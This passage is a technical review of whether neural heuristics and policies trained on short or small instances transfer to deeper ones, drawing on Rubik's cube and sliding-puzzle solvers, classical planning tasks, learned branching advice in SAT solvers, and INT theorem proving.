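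DeepCubeA also found shortest solutions for the three cubes known to be 26 turns from solved. Random scrambles would almost never produce these cubes, so in this case the network went beyond its training states, though only by a few turns and with a search that generated about 5 million nodes per cube.

The 15-puzzle shows the effect of extra depth more clearly. DeepCubeA found a shortest solution for 99.4% of random instances, but for only 3 of the 17 states farthest from the goal, where its solutions were 2.8 moves too long on average. Its learned heuristic must be worse on these states, because if every move carried the same small risk of a detour, a success rate of 99.4% at 52 moves would still be about 99% at 80. Presumably, scrambles rarely reach states this far from the goal. The practical loss was small, since solutions for these states were only 3.5% longer than necessary.

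On the cube, too, Agostinelli and colleagues found the estimates were less accurate far from the goal, although on average they still put the harder scrambles in the right order. Training on exact distances gave no better results, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause of the errors.

Finding short solutions depended heavily on the search as well as the network. When the search expanded one node at a time and ignored the path cost, Agostinelli and colleagues got solutions averaging 59 turns after generating about 7,000 nodes. Expanding 10,000 nodes at a time reduced the average to 22 turns but generated 1.9 million nodes. If the network had always ranked the best turn first, expanding one node at a time would have been enough to find the shortest solutions.

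### Capping the training depth

Bettker and colleagues ran something close to a direct test of depth transfer. For each of seven small planning tasks they fixed the goal, sampled 1% of the states by working backwards from it, and limited how many steps back the sampling could go. They then ran greedy best-first search from 50 other states. It solved every instance, so the comparison is in expansions:

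| Task | Greatest distance to the goal | Limit at half that distance | Limit at that distance | Limit of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 1,280 | 43 | 61 |
| 8-puzzle | 31 | 113 | 66 | 146 |
| Scanalyzer | 15 | 93 | 63 | 39 |
| Rovers | 19 | 32 | 18 | 17 |
| Visitall | 15 | 46 | 29 | 21 |
| Transport | 17 | 49 | 48 | 103 |
| Grid | 32 | 95 | 122 | 148 |

Halving the depth limit increased search effort 30-fold in Blocksworld, made no difference in Transport and helped in Grid. A shorter walk doesn't reach the far states, but it also overstates distances less, which is probably why Grid did best with the lowest limit.

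Another of their experiments avoids this problem by giving every sample its exact distance. One network learned from a breadth-first search, which collects the states nearest the goal until it has enough, and another learned from random walks. In Blocksworld the two sets of samples had similar average distances, 10.8 and 11.9 steps, yet the search needed 1,881 expansions with the first network and 34 with the second. The random walks reach some distant states that a breadth-first search of this size does not, and those few samples seem to account for the difference. On the 8-puzzle the figures were 930 and 85, while in Rovers they were almost equal, at 12 and 11.

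There is less evidence about the predicted distances themselves. In one Blocksworld experiment, the limit was 17 steps, while the farthest state was 24 steps away and the average state 18.8. The training labels were almost exact, with an average error of 0.2, but the network's predictions were off by an average of 2.9 over the whole state space. This doesn't show that the network extrapolated, because predicting 17 for every state could have given an error as low as 1.8. Bettker and colleagues report only the average over all states, so we can't tell whether the predictions kept rising past 17, levelled off or scattered.

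They did find a simple remedy, which was to replace 20% of the samples with randomly generated states and label nearly all of these one step farther from the goal than the farthest ordinary sample. In Blocksworld this cut expansions from 80 to 43. Across the seven tasks, the average prediction error doubled from 3.6 to 7.4, yet expansions fell by about a quarter. The high labels were essential, since expansions rose to over 3,000 when the random states got labels between 1 and 5 instead.

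Bettker and colleagues suspect that the high labels steer the search towards states where the network has learned good estimates, though they did not test this. Their explanation would fit the tendency of best-first search to expand states whose distance the network underestimates, because a network that gives high estimates for all unfamiliar states underestimates fewer of them.

### Bootstrapping from easy instances to hard ones

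Scrambles near the goal are easy to generate, but a system can also let the solver find out which instances are easy. Arfaee, Zilles and Holte, in *Bootstrap Learning of Heuristic Functions*, start with a weak heuristic and a set of 500 or 5,000 random instances without solutions. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Try to solve every remaining instance with the current heuristic, allowing one second for each.
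2. For each instance solved, record every state on the solution path and its number of steps to the goal.
3. If more than 75 instances were solved, train a new heuristic on these records and remove the solved instances from the set. Otherwise, keep the heuristic and double the time limit.
4. Stop when fewer than 75 instances remain or the time limit exceeds 512 seconds.

If the first heuristic is too weak to solve enough instances, the method first trains on instances generated by walking backward from the goal, with longer walks each round. If the walks lengthen too quickly, the current heuristic can't solve the new instances, and if too slowly, it learns little from them. The 24-puzzle needed eight such rounds before the main loop could begin with 5,000 instances.

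The searches use IDA*, a version of A* that needs very little memory. The network has only three hidden units. Its inputs are mostly the values of weak heuristics, which probably makes extrapolation easier than from raw tile positions.

| Puzzle and number of training instances | Total training time | Nodes per test instance, first heuristic | Nodes per test instance, last heuristic | Excess solution length, first and last |
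|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle, 5,000 | 2 hours | 389,000 | 10,000 | 1.2%, 7.7% |
| 15 blocks, 5,000 | 8 hours | 2.3 billion | 156,000 | 1.6%, 7.3% |
| 24-puzzle, 500 | 2 days | 2.2 billion | 165 million | 5.1%, 6.1% |
| 24-puzzle, 5,000 | 18 days | 1.3 billion | 5.2 million | 5.4%, 9.6% |

Bootstrapping only requires each heuristic to transfer to instances slightly harder than those it learned from. More instances help because they include more hard ones and keep the process going for longer. But a solution that is too long produces labels that are too high, which makes the next heuristic overestimate and find even longer solutions.

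Ferber et al. (2022) applied bootstrapping to neural heuristics for planning, partly because transferring knowledge from small instances to large ones "might work only for particular domains and instance distributions". Their method lengthens its backward walks once it can solve more than 95% of the instances the current walks produce. Bettker and colleagues compared published results on ten domains and found that this method solved an average of 45% of instances, against 73% for their own backward sampling, which involves no solving. The set-ups differed, and results varied widely by domain. In Storage, bootstrapping solved 89% of instances and backward sampling 22%, while in Blocksworld bootstrapping solved none.

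### Adding a policy to the search

The same loop can train a policy as well. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, combined a policy with a distance estimate in a search called PHS*. The ratio d/π that Levin tree search uses takes no account of how far away the goal is. PHS* estimates what that ratio will be when the path reaches a solution:

(g + h) / π^(1 + h/g).

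Here g is the length of the path so far, h the estimated number of steps left and π the probability of the path. The exponent assumes that the policy will be as confident on the remaining steps as it has been so far. For example, one node might be at depth 10 with probability 0.5 and an estimated 20 steps left, and another at depth 20 with probability 0.25 and an estimated 2 steps left. Levin tree search scores them 20 and 80 and expands the first. PHS* scores them 240 and 101 and expands the second.

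Orseau and Lelis trained each search for seven days, doubling its budget whenever a full pass through the training set solved nothing new. Their results on 1,000 test instances per puzzle were:

| Search | Sokoban, solved | Sokoban, expansions | 24-puzzle, solved | 24-puzzle, expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHS* | 1,000 | 1,522 | 1,000 | 2,867 |
| WA* (w = 1.5) | 1,000 | 3,729 | 1,000 | 1,990 |
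| Levin tree search | 1,000 | 2,640 | 9 | 39,006 |
| Greedy best-first search | 914 | 5,040 | 0 | – |
| MCTS | 229 | 10,021 | 0 | – |

Levin tree search did well on Sokoban, where its solutions averaged 40 steps, but poorly on the 24-puzzle, where it found only nine solutions, averaging 145 steps. A rough calculation shows how depth could cause this. The search needs at most d/p^d expansions to find a solution of d steps if the policy gives the right action probability p at each step. If we treat the Sokoban averages as one instance, this limit implies that p was at most 0.90. With the same p, the limit for 145 steps would be more than 500 million expansions. The puzzles also differ in other ways, and Orseau and Lelis expect that more training would have helped.

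The 24-puzzle results also provide some evidence of transfer to greater depth. The training instances came from backward walks of 50 to 1,000 steps, while the test instances were random arrangements, which Orseau and Lelis describe as often harder. WA* and PHS* solved all the test instances with modest effort, but PHS* found long solutions, averaging 224 moves against 130 for WA*.

### When the first solution never comes

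Aichmüller and colleagues' planner had the same training instances but never solved a 24-puzzle. They attribute the failure to the lack of easy instances, an untrained network that offers no guidance, and a fixed search budget. Their GNN is also slower than Orseau and Lelis's fixed-size networks, so it searches fewer states in the same time.

On a 5×5 board, the blank has on average a little over two moves that don't undo the previous one, which gives about 7 million sequences of 20 moves. The shortest walks in the training set had 50 moves, so the loop was hard to start. An unguided search could easily solve instances five moves from the goal, but the training set had none. Adding some would probably have started the loop, although we can't know how far it would have got.

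Several papers by Feng, Gomes and Selman use a curriculum to bridge this kind of gap in Sokoban. The system in *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) solved hard instances within a day of training that other solvers of the time could not solve in any reasonable time. *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021) automated the choice of training instances, with a system that selects from a pool of unsolved instances of varying difficulty based on its own progress. The paper reports that a larger pool narrows the "hardness gap", so the system can advance in smaller steps. Training continues until the hard instances are solved, so these results differ from zero-shot transfer, where the network must handle greater depth without further training.

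### Larger cubes

In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) present a method that finds shorter solutions to 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes than any other available solver. On the standard cube, it finds a shortest solution more than 98% of the time, compared with 60.3% for DeepCubeA.

Their network estimates a diffusion distance, which reflects how random walks spread through the states and can differ from the shortest path length. They combine it with beam search, which advances one move at a time and keeps only the W best states at each step. The states compared at each step were all reached in the same number of moves, so the estimates only need to rank them correctly.

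*Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) changes the training instead. It trains a type of network originally designed to sample objects in proportion to a reward to find short paths. On the 2×2×2 cube, greedy execution solved every test instance, whereas the solver of Chervov and colleagues found no solutions at small beam widths and needed a beam 16 times wider to find optimal ones. On the standard cube, the new method did better at beam widths up to 512, and the two performed about equally well from 4,096 upwards.

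## SAT solving: branching advice learned on small formulas

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of finding values, true or false, for the variables of a logical formula so that the whole formula is true, or proving that no such values exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuits and software. A formula in the standard form is a list of clauses, and each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or". For example, these four clauses make up one formula:

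(x or y), (not x or z), (not y or z), (not z or w).

Setting x, z and w to true satisfies all four, whatever the value of y.

The main kind of SAT solver always gets the right answer if it has enough time, so branching advice can only make it faster or slower, whereas a learned planning policy can fail to reach the goal. Depth also means something different in SAT solving than in planning. A branch of the search cannot contain more decisions than the formula has variables, so harder formulas mostly lead to more branches. An unsatisfiable formula has no solution to find, so the solver has to rule out every branch.

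### Where advice enters a solver

A backtracking solver picks a variable, gives it a value, and works out which other values follow. The choice is called a decision, and each forced value is called a propagation. If the solver starts the example by setting w to false, the last clause forces z to be false, the second and third force x and y to be false, and the first clause fails. The solver has to backtrack after this conflict. If it had started by setting x to true, it would have found a solution without any conflict.

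Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They trace each conflict to its cause and add a clause that rules out that cause. In the example, the solver would learn that z must be true. From time to time, solvers also restart, undoing their decisions but keeping the learned clauses.

Many CDCL solvers keep an activity score for each variable and branch on the unassigned variable with the highest score. The scores usually start at zero. Each conflict raises the scores of the variables involved, and older contributions fade. The scores therefore provide little guidance at first and much more after a few thousand conflicts.

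A network can advise on which variable to choose or which value to try first. It can run once, before the search, or repeatedly during it. Repeated runs take a lot of time. *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (Tönshoff and Grohe, 2025) reports that ordinary solvers commonly make more than 10,000 decisions per second, while one run of its network takes 0.02 to 0.12 seconds. At 10,000 decisions per second, a solver could make 200 to 1,200 decisions in that time.

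### NeuroSAT, Graph-Q-SAT and Neuro#

NeuroSAT, one of the first well-known neural networks for SAT, works without a conventional solver. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained this graph neural network on random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The formulas came in pairs that differed by a single negation, one satisfiable and one not, and the network learned only to predict whether a formula was satisfiable. When it predicted "satisfiable", Selsam and colleagues could almost always extract a solution from its internal vectors.

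NeuroSAT solved 70% of satisfiable formulas with 40 variables but fewer than 10% of those with 200 when it ran for the 26 rounds of message passing used in training. It solved 25% of the larger ones with four times as many rounds, so too few rounds explain part of the drop but not most of it. The methods tested in *NSNet* (2022) also generally solved more formulas with more rounds, both on formulas of the training size and on larger ones. NeuroSAT cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, and Selsam and colleagues saw no obvious way for it to beat existing solvers.

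*Can Q-Learning with Graph Networks Learn a Generalizable Branching Heuristic* (Kurin, Whiteson and colleagues, 2019) describes Graph-Q-SAT, a network that makes branching decisions inside MiniSat, a small CDCL solver. The network was trained on satisfiable random formulas with 50 variables. It gives each unassigned variable two Q-values, one for true and one for false, and the solver picks the variable and value with the highest Q-value. In the main tests, the network made at most the first 500 decisions, and after that MiniSat chose variables by its activity scores. The table shows how many times more decisions MiniSat needed without the network, as a median over test formulas. Each range covers five training runs.

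| Variables | Satisfiable formulas | Unsatisfiable formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3–2.7 | 2.1–2.5 |
| 100 | 3.5–4.4 | 1.9–2.7 |
| 250 | 2.9–5.2 | 1.3–1.6 |

On satisfiable formulas, the advantage was larger at 250 variables than at 50, although the network made only a few percent of the decisions at the larger size. Kurin and colleagues point out that this increase may also mean that MiniSat scales badly on these formulas. On unsatisfiable formulas, the advantage shrank. A few good early decisions can lead straight towards a solution if one exists, but to show that a formula is unsatisfiable, the solver must rule out every possible assignment.

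A network trained on formulas with 100 variables was less stable and generalised less well than one trained on formulas with 50. Kurin and colleagues suspect that longer searches make it harder to learn which decisions were responsible for the result.

Neuro# applies the same idea to model counting, the task of counting a formula's solutions. A counting program has to explore both values of every variable it branches on, but when the remaining clauses fall into groups with no variables in common, it can count each group separately and multiply the results. Two groups of 20 variables have about 2 million assignments between them, while 40 connected variables have about a trillion. So the choice of branching variable can matter a great deal at every level of the search.

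In *Learning Branching Heuristics for Propositional Model Counting*, Vaezipoor, Lederman and colleagues (2020) trained a GNN to choose each branch in the model counter SharpSAT. The training searches ran for up to about 1,000 steps, with up to 20,000 choices at each step. The formulas came from structured families, such as Sudoku, cellular automata and robots moving on a grid. The network reduced the number of steps on much larger formulas from the same family. In some families it also made the program faster by orders of magnitude, even though the network ran at every decision.

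### An initial order learned from 20 to 40 variables

Running the network only once avoids most of the extra time. NeuroBack (2024) does this to predict which variables have the same value in every solution, and the solver tries that value first. Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, call it one of the few learned methods that make a leading solver faster on large industrial formulas. Their own network scores every variable before the search to predict a branching order, and the solver uses this ranking to set its initial activity scores.

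To train such a network, they needed examples of good variable orders and tried three ways to get them. One was to solve the formula once and rank variables by how many conflicts they took part in. Another was to put each variable first in turn, shuffle the rest, and average the number of propagations over many runs. The third was to start with random orders and keep making swaps that reduced the number of propagations.

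The training set had 9,000 random formulas with 20 to 40 variables, half of them satisfiable, and the test formulas had 20 to 250 variables. On formulas with up to 200 variables, the learned branching orders greatly reduced the number of propagations, sometimes by more than 50%. In CaDiCaL, a leading CDCL solver, the reduction was still noticeable on formulas 5 to 10 times larger than those in training, but it shrank rapidly beyond that. The network helped less in MiniSat.

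The saving was measured against an order that follows the variables' numbers, which are arbitrary in a random formula, so it shows that the learned order beats an uninformed one. That may not require a sophisticated network. The predicted orders had rank correlations of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.06 with the three kinds of training order, yet all three networks saved about the same amount. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the networks learned some common feature. That feature could be as simple as how often a variable occurs.

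The method saves time only in a narrow range of formula sizes. When the network runs on an ordinary processor, it saves more time than it takes to run only above about 150 variables, and the savings are already shrinking not far above 200. A graphics processor would lower the 150-variable threshold.

Eriksson and colleagues also used G4SATBench, a benchmark that generates random, combinatorial and industrial-like formulas. They trained on 14,000 formulas of medium difficulty and tested on 1,400 hard ones. In CaDiCaL, two of the three networks cut propagations by 10–20% on the easier test formulas, but there was no clear difference on those that needed more than 100,000 propagations. There was also no significant difference on the 2024 SAT Competition formulas, but this does not show that transfer from small to large formulas failed, because the network for that test had trained on industrial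 formulas from earlier competitions.

### Why the savings fade

Eriksson and colleagues suggest two causes, one of which is that the solver's own scores soon overwrite the initial order. If scores shrink by 5% at each conflict, an initial score has 0.6% of its weight left after 100 conflicts. Overwriting would also explain why MiniSat benefits less than CaDiCaL, which stores the order both in its scores and in a queue, and uses both to choose variables.

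They tested this by adding the suggested order back into MiniSat's scores at every restart. On larger formulas, the solver was fastest without these additions. This is evidence against overwriting as the full explanation, although the additions may have slowed the solver by disturbing scores it needed.

The other suggested cause is that good orders are harder to predict for hard formulas. The rank correlation for the second kind of training order fell from 0.33 on random formulas to 0.15 on G4SATBench. But for the order based on conflicts it hardly changed, from 0.37 to 0.36, and the savings still disappeared. Prediction errors also cannot explain why the reminders failed, because the reminder experiment used orders taken from actual conflicts instead of the network's predictions.

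Another of their measurements suggests a third explanation. They chose 50 variables at random, put each one first in 1,000 orderings that were otherwise random, and compared the average solving times. The table shows how much faster CaDiCaL was with the best of the 50 first than with the median one first, and gives the same comparison for a variable at the edge of the top tenth.

| Variables in the random formula | Median time | Speedup, best variable | Speedup, edge of top tenth |
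|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0007 s | 2,233% | 536% |
| 150 | 0.016 s | 63% | 31% |
| 200 | 0.12 s | 13% | 9% |
| 250 | 0.98 s | 5.6% | 4.1% |

The first decision may matter less as the search grows. Suppose a good start saves 1,000 conflicts before the solver restarts and its scores change. That halves a search of 2,000 conflicts but shortens one of 100,000 by only 1%. Even a perfect first choice would then barely shorten the search on a hard formula, and repeating it later would not help.

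The evidence for this is thin, because each row of the table comes from a single formula. The first row also depends on differences of less than a thousandth of a second. Four industrial formulas gave speedups of 0.8%, 2.0%, 6.4% and 22.5%, with the largest on the formula with the most variables, about 135,000. The measurement also can't fully separate this explanation from overwriting, since the solver could later move the chosen variable down the order. A better test would keep the advice in place throughout the search.

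### Weights that last the whole search

Tönshoff and Grohe's network runs once and gives every variable a weight and a preferred first value. In Glucose, a CDCL solver, each conflict then raises a variable's activity by its weight times the usual amount, so a variable with weight 2 gains activity twice as fast as usual. The weights apply throughout the search, but Glucose may replace the preferred values as it goes.

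Training used reinforcement learning. For each training formula, the procedure sampled 40 sets of weights, ran the solver with each, and made the sets that led to fewer decisions more likely. Each combination of solver and formula family had its own network. The random formulas had 200 variables in training and 300 to 400 in testing. The second family encodes the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that linked nodes differ. Its graphs had 300 nodes in training and 400 to 600 in testing.

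The third family comes from attacks on a cipher in which the solver is given some of the bits, called "help bits". The training formulas had 22 help bits and the hardest test formulas had 10. The solver must therefore find 12 more bits, which means 4,096 times as many possibilities, but the average number of variables rises only from 529 to 551. The test formulas need more search at almost the same size, like a Rubik's Cube that has been scrambled more thoroughly.

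The other solver they used, March, backtracks and chooses each variable by estimating the effects of the possible choices. The table shows the changes on unsatisfiable test formulas. The times in seconds include the network's running time.

| Test formulas | Glucose, decisions | Glucose, seconds | March, decisions | March, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 300 variables | −30% | −47% | 0% | +3% |
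| Random, 400 variables | −6% | −41% | −1% | 0% |
| Colouring, 400 nodes | −51% | −59% | −44% | −40% |
| Colouring, 600 nodes | −9% | −20% | −39% | −37% |
| Cipher, 20 help bits | −93% | −87% | −68% | −50% |
| Cipher, 10 help bits | −60% | −60% | −66% | −64% |

In Glucose, the saving in decisions shrank quickly on random and colouring formulas, even though the weights applied to every conflict. Overwriting is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the advice becomes less useful. The advice may also help Glucose less once it has learned from millions of conflicts. In March, which has no such running scores, the saving on colouring formulas stayed near 40% while the search grew about 70-fold. On cipher formulas, the saving was 68% with 20 help bits, 84% with 15 and 66% with 10, while the search grew more than 500-fold.

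Satisfiable random formulas were again easier to speed up. On those with 400 variables, the network cut Glucose's decisions by 54% and its solving time by 69%.

Running time doesn't always change in proportion to the number of decisions. On the largest unsatisfiable random formulas, Glucose made only 6% fewer decisions but took 41% less time, because each decision took 53 microseconds on average instead of 86. Decisions may have been faster because there were fewer or shorter learned clauses to check.

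Tönshoff and Grohe also trained a network to predict fixed values, as NeuroBack does, and turned its predictions into weights and first values. This approach beat their own method in Glucose on satisfiable random formulas with 300 variables but not on larger ones, and it did much worse on unsatisfiable formulas.

Another earlier system, NeuroCore, predicts which variables belong to a contradictory part of the formula and periodically resets the activity scores accordingly. Tönshoff and Grohe note that its developers later got almost the same improvement from an untrained network with random weights, so a faster solver is not proof of learning. There is better evidence that Tönshoff and Grohe's network learned something about the formulas, since the weights learned with Glucose and with March correlate at 0.73 to 0.85.

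### A few calls during the search

In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) have CaDiCaL query a network three or five times during its search. The network receives the current values and the learned clauses, so its advice can change between queries. To create training data, they stopped the solver at up to six points per formula and tried up to 16 different decisions at each, rerunning the search to the same point every time. They labelled one decision as better than another only if it was not worse on any measure of the outcome.

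The training formulas had 40 to 200 variables and came from three G4SATBench families. SR formulas are random, like those used for NeuroSAT, while the CA and PS generators produce formulas with some features of industrial ones. Sun and colleagues ran the same networks, with three calls per search, on hard formulas with 200 to 400 variables (200 to 300 for PS). For each formula, the ratio is the number of propagations with the network divided by the number without it, and the table gives the median.

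| Family | Total propagations, training sizes | Total propagations, hard | Median ratio, training sizes | Median ratio, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | −37% | −28% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| CA | −9% | −3% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PS | −31% | −4% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In the PS row, the typical hard formula still needed only half as many propagations, but the total barely fell. This can happen when a few very long searches dominate the total. For example, if nine formulas go from 1,000 propagations to 500 and a tenth stays at a million, the median ratio is 0.5 but the total falls by less than half a percent. So the network probably helped on most of the hard PS formulas but not on the ones that took the longest. Eriksson and colleagues' results on G4SATBench showed the same pattern.

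These savings did not make the solver faster, at least at the training sizes. CaDiCaL often solves formulas of that size within milliseconds, while the network's three calls took 42 to 60 milliseconds per formula. Sun and colleagues also ran other methods in CaDiCaL, and these had the same problem. One call to Tönshoff and Grohe's network took 15 to 24 milliseconds, and five calls to Graph-Q-SAT took 103 to 251 milliseconds.

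When searches are long, a network can save more time than it takes to run. Sun and colleagues trained another network on SAT Competition formulas from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on the 1,200 from 2023 to 2025. Each call to the network took 8 to 10 seconds on average, but the total time on the 752 formulas that CaDiCaL solved both with and without it still fell by 10%. CaDiCaL solved 21 formulas only with the network and 16 only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since the training formulas also came from the competition, this is evidence of transfer to later years rather than from small formulas to large ones.

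### Does structure help?

These results are mixed on whether advice transfers better within structured families. Neuro# did well on much larger formulas from such families, and Tönshoff and Grohe's network saved far more on unsatisfiable formulas from the cipher than on unsatisfiable random ones. But in Sun and colleagues' tests, savings in total propagations held up best on random SR formulas and nearly vanished on the two families that imitate industrial structure.

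Training on the same family of formulas as the test problems seems to matter more. Kurin and colleagues took the network trained on random formulas and tested it on graph colouring. At 90 variables, MiniSat needed 1.5 times as many decisions without the network as with it. At 600 variables it needed 0.67 times as many, so the advice was making the search longer. With a network trained on colouring formulas of 225 variables, the ratio at 600 variables was still 1.7.

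Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, using networks that only predict whether a formula is satisfiable. One network, trained on SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables, was about 90% accurate or better on another kind of random formula, but mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing on colouring and clique problems.

NeuroSAT also did worse on larger formulas from the same SR family, with accuracy falling from about 95% at the training sizes to between 54% and 59% at 100 to 200 variables. The choice of small training formulas made some difference. Fu and colleagues split the training formulas into halves by various properties, including the entropy of the formula's graph, a measure of how widely its connections are spread. At 40 to 100 variables, training on the high-entropy half gave 73.8% accuracy and training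 on the low-entropy half gave 64.8%. They suspect that high-entropy formulas resemble larger ones more closely. But entropy tends to rise with the number of variables, so the high-entropy half may simply have contained the larger training formulas.

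## Proofs of controlled length: inequalities and simple arithmetic

A formal proof is a sequence of steps that a computer can check, so finding one is again a search for a path to a goal. Longer proofs in human-written math libraries usually also concern harder subjects, so researchers have generated artificial theorems to vary the length and little else. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and use small networks on easy mathematics, but few later ones control proof length as closely.

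### How INT sets the length of a proof

In *INT* (2020), Wu, Jiang and colleagues generate theorems by starting from a trivial statement and applying one axiom after another. Starting from a = a, four axioms could produce the following:

1. a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c, because addition is associative.
2. a + (b + c) = (b + a) + c, because a + b equals b + a.
3. a + (b + c) ≥ (b + a) + c, because equal quantities are also at least as large as each other.
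4. a + (b + c) + d ≥ (b + a) + c + e, given the premise d ≥ e.

The agent receives only the last line and the premise. It can prove the theorem in four steps by working back to the trivial statement. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) point out in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* that the generator does not guarantee the shortest proof, so a shorter one may exist, and the chosen length is an upper limit on the depth.

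At each step, the agent picks one of 18 axioms and the parts of the current expressions to apply it to, so it can have up to 1.3 million possible actions. Theorems with longer proofs tend to contain more symbols, so instance size and branching factor still rise somewhat with length. But the generator can also make the expressions larger without adding steps, by starting from a + b = a + b instead of a = a.

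### Compounding errors and worse choices

Wu and colleagues trained networks to copy the generated proofs, using 1.5 million theorems per experiment. They tested each network on 1,000 new theorems, with a limit of 15 steps per proof. In their experiments on length, every generated proof used three different axioms. The table shows the share of theorems that GNN agents proved without search. The last column is a prediction from the agent's result on three-step theorems, assuming its accuracy per step stays the same.

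| Proofs in training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 7 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 92% | 50% | 25% | 82% |
| 5 steps | 91% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 7 steps | 81% | 70% | 58% | 61% |

The prediction multiplies the probabilities of success at each step. If an agent proves 92% of three-step theorems, its accuracy per step is the cube root of 0.92, or about 0.973. Its predicted success rate on seven-step theorems is then 0.973 to the seventh power, or about 82%.

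Compounding errors alone roughly explain the results of the agent trained on seven-step proofs. Compounding would give success rates of 70% at five steps and 61% at seven, and the agent reached 70% and 58%. The agent trained on three-step proofs did far worse than compounding alone would explain. Its 25% success rate at seven steps implies an accuracy of about 0.82 per step, down from 0.97, so it also made worse choices at each step.

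The calculation is rough because it treats every mistake as fatal. With a limit of 15 steps, an agent can make a useless move on a seven-step theorem and still finish. For the agent trained on seven steps, successful proofs took an average of 5.0 steps on three-step theorems and 8.4 on seven-step ones, so its step count grew by a factor of 1.7, not 2.3. (The paper's text says each failure counts as 15 steps, but the averages are too low for that, so they must cover only successful proofs.) With a factor of 1.7, compounding predicts 70% at seven steps, so this agent's choices probably got somewhat worse too. For the agent trained on three steps, the same correction leaves the prediction at 82%.

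The results also vary with the training run and the type of network. The table shows the better of two runs, but over five runs, GNN agents trained on three-step proofs averaged only 16.5% on seven-step theorems. Wu and colleagues also trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, which read the theorem as text. Those trained on seven-step proofs solved 96.6%, 87.0% and 75.1% of theorems at the three lengths. If their accuracy per step had stayed constant, they would have solved 92% at seven steps, so even training on long proofs did not prevent that accuracy from falling.

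### What is new in a longer proof

Larger expressions probably explain part of the transformers' decline. When Wu and colleagues enlarged the starting statement without adding steps, the transformers' success rate fell by an average of 26% with one extra arithmetic operation and 32% with two. The GNN agents' success rate fell by at most 3%, so size alone is unlikely to explain why the GNN agents did so badly on longer proofs.

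Longer proofs also contain new sequences of axioms. An agent trained only on three-step proofs with three different axioms has never seen an axiom applied twice in the same proof, but every seven-step proof in these tests repeats at least one. With 18 axioms to choose from, there are 4,896 three-step sequences that use three different axioms and about 1.5 million seven-step sequences that use exactly three.

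Agents can do much worse on new axiom sequences even when proof length stays the same. GNN agents trained on only 100 axiom sequences solved 88% of theorems built from those sequences and 21% of theorems built from others. Agents trained on 5,000 sequences solved 76% and 75%, respectively.

The agent trained on short proofs also lacks experience of states far from the end. Three-step proofs only include states up to three steps from completion, while seven-step proofs include those as well as states four to seven steps away.

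### Search makes up part of the difference

Wu and colleagues also ran the GNN agents inside MCTS with 200 simulations. The search compared only the 18 axioms, and the trained agent chose where to apply them.

| Proofs in training | 3 steps, with MCTS | 5 steps, with MCTS | 7 steps, with MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 98% | 64% | 40% |
| 5 steps | 97% | 92% | 78% |
| 7 steps | 96% | 92% | 81% |

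Search helped every agent at every proof length, unlike in the planning competition, where WA* usually did worse than greedy execution. These proofs are much shorter than most competition plans, and the search compares at most 18 options at each step.

MCTS helped most where the agent had trained on long proofs. Of the seven-step theorems that the agent had failed to prove, MCTS solved about a fifth when the agent had trained on three-step proofs and more than half when it had trained on seven-step proofs. MCTS cannot correct an agent that applies the right axiom in the wrong place, which may be one reason for the difference.

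Without search, the agent trained on five-step proofs did best of the three on average, and even beat the one trained on seven-step proofs on seven-step theorems. With search, the agent trained on seven steps was slightly ahead. Testing without search can therefore be misleading about which training length will work best with search.

### Searching several steps at a time

Czechowski and colleagues tried searching over subgoals on INT. One network takes a state and generates several subgoals, which are states that could lie three steps further along a proof. Another network searches for the steps to each subgoal, and the program discards any subgoal it cannot reach. A value function then ranks the rest for best-first search. About half of the generated subgoals were unreachable, but the method still needed much less search. With a budget of 400 nodes, it proved 99%, 99% and 91% of theorems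 with proofs of 5, 10 and 15 steps, compared with 93%, 72% and 47% for best-first search over single steps.

They suggest that subgoals make errors in the value function less harmful. A correct step reduces the distance to the end of the proof by only one, so a small error can make it look like a step backwards. A four-step jump reduces the distance by four, and the error is no larger. Along the proofs that their method found, the value got worse in 32% of single steps but in only 2% of four-step jumps. They also built an artificial grid where they could add random errors of any size to the true distances. When the errors had a standard deviation of 10 steps, ordinary best-first search reached the goal in 14% of trials, while a search with four-step jumps reached it in every trial.

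*Fast and Precise* (Zawalski, Tyrolski and colleagues, 2022) added subgoals at different distances. Its method, AdaSubS, tries three-step jumps first and uses shorter ones only when it gets stuck. It was trained on 15-step proofs and tested on proofs of up to 28 steps, with a budget of 5,000 nodes. AdaSubS proved about 95% of theorems at 15 steps, and at 28 steps its success rate was still more than half that. The earlier method, which used one fixed distance, had lost half its success rate at 21 steps.

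If length mattered only because errors compound, AdaSubS's success rate would have fallen from 95% to about 91%. But this calculation fits an agent that follows a single path better than it fits a search, which can recover from errors but can also run out of nodes. Under the model of search effort, a search may need far more than 5,000 nodes for a longer proof even if its guidance is equally accurate at every depth. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the guidance got worse or the node budget was too small.

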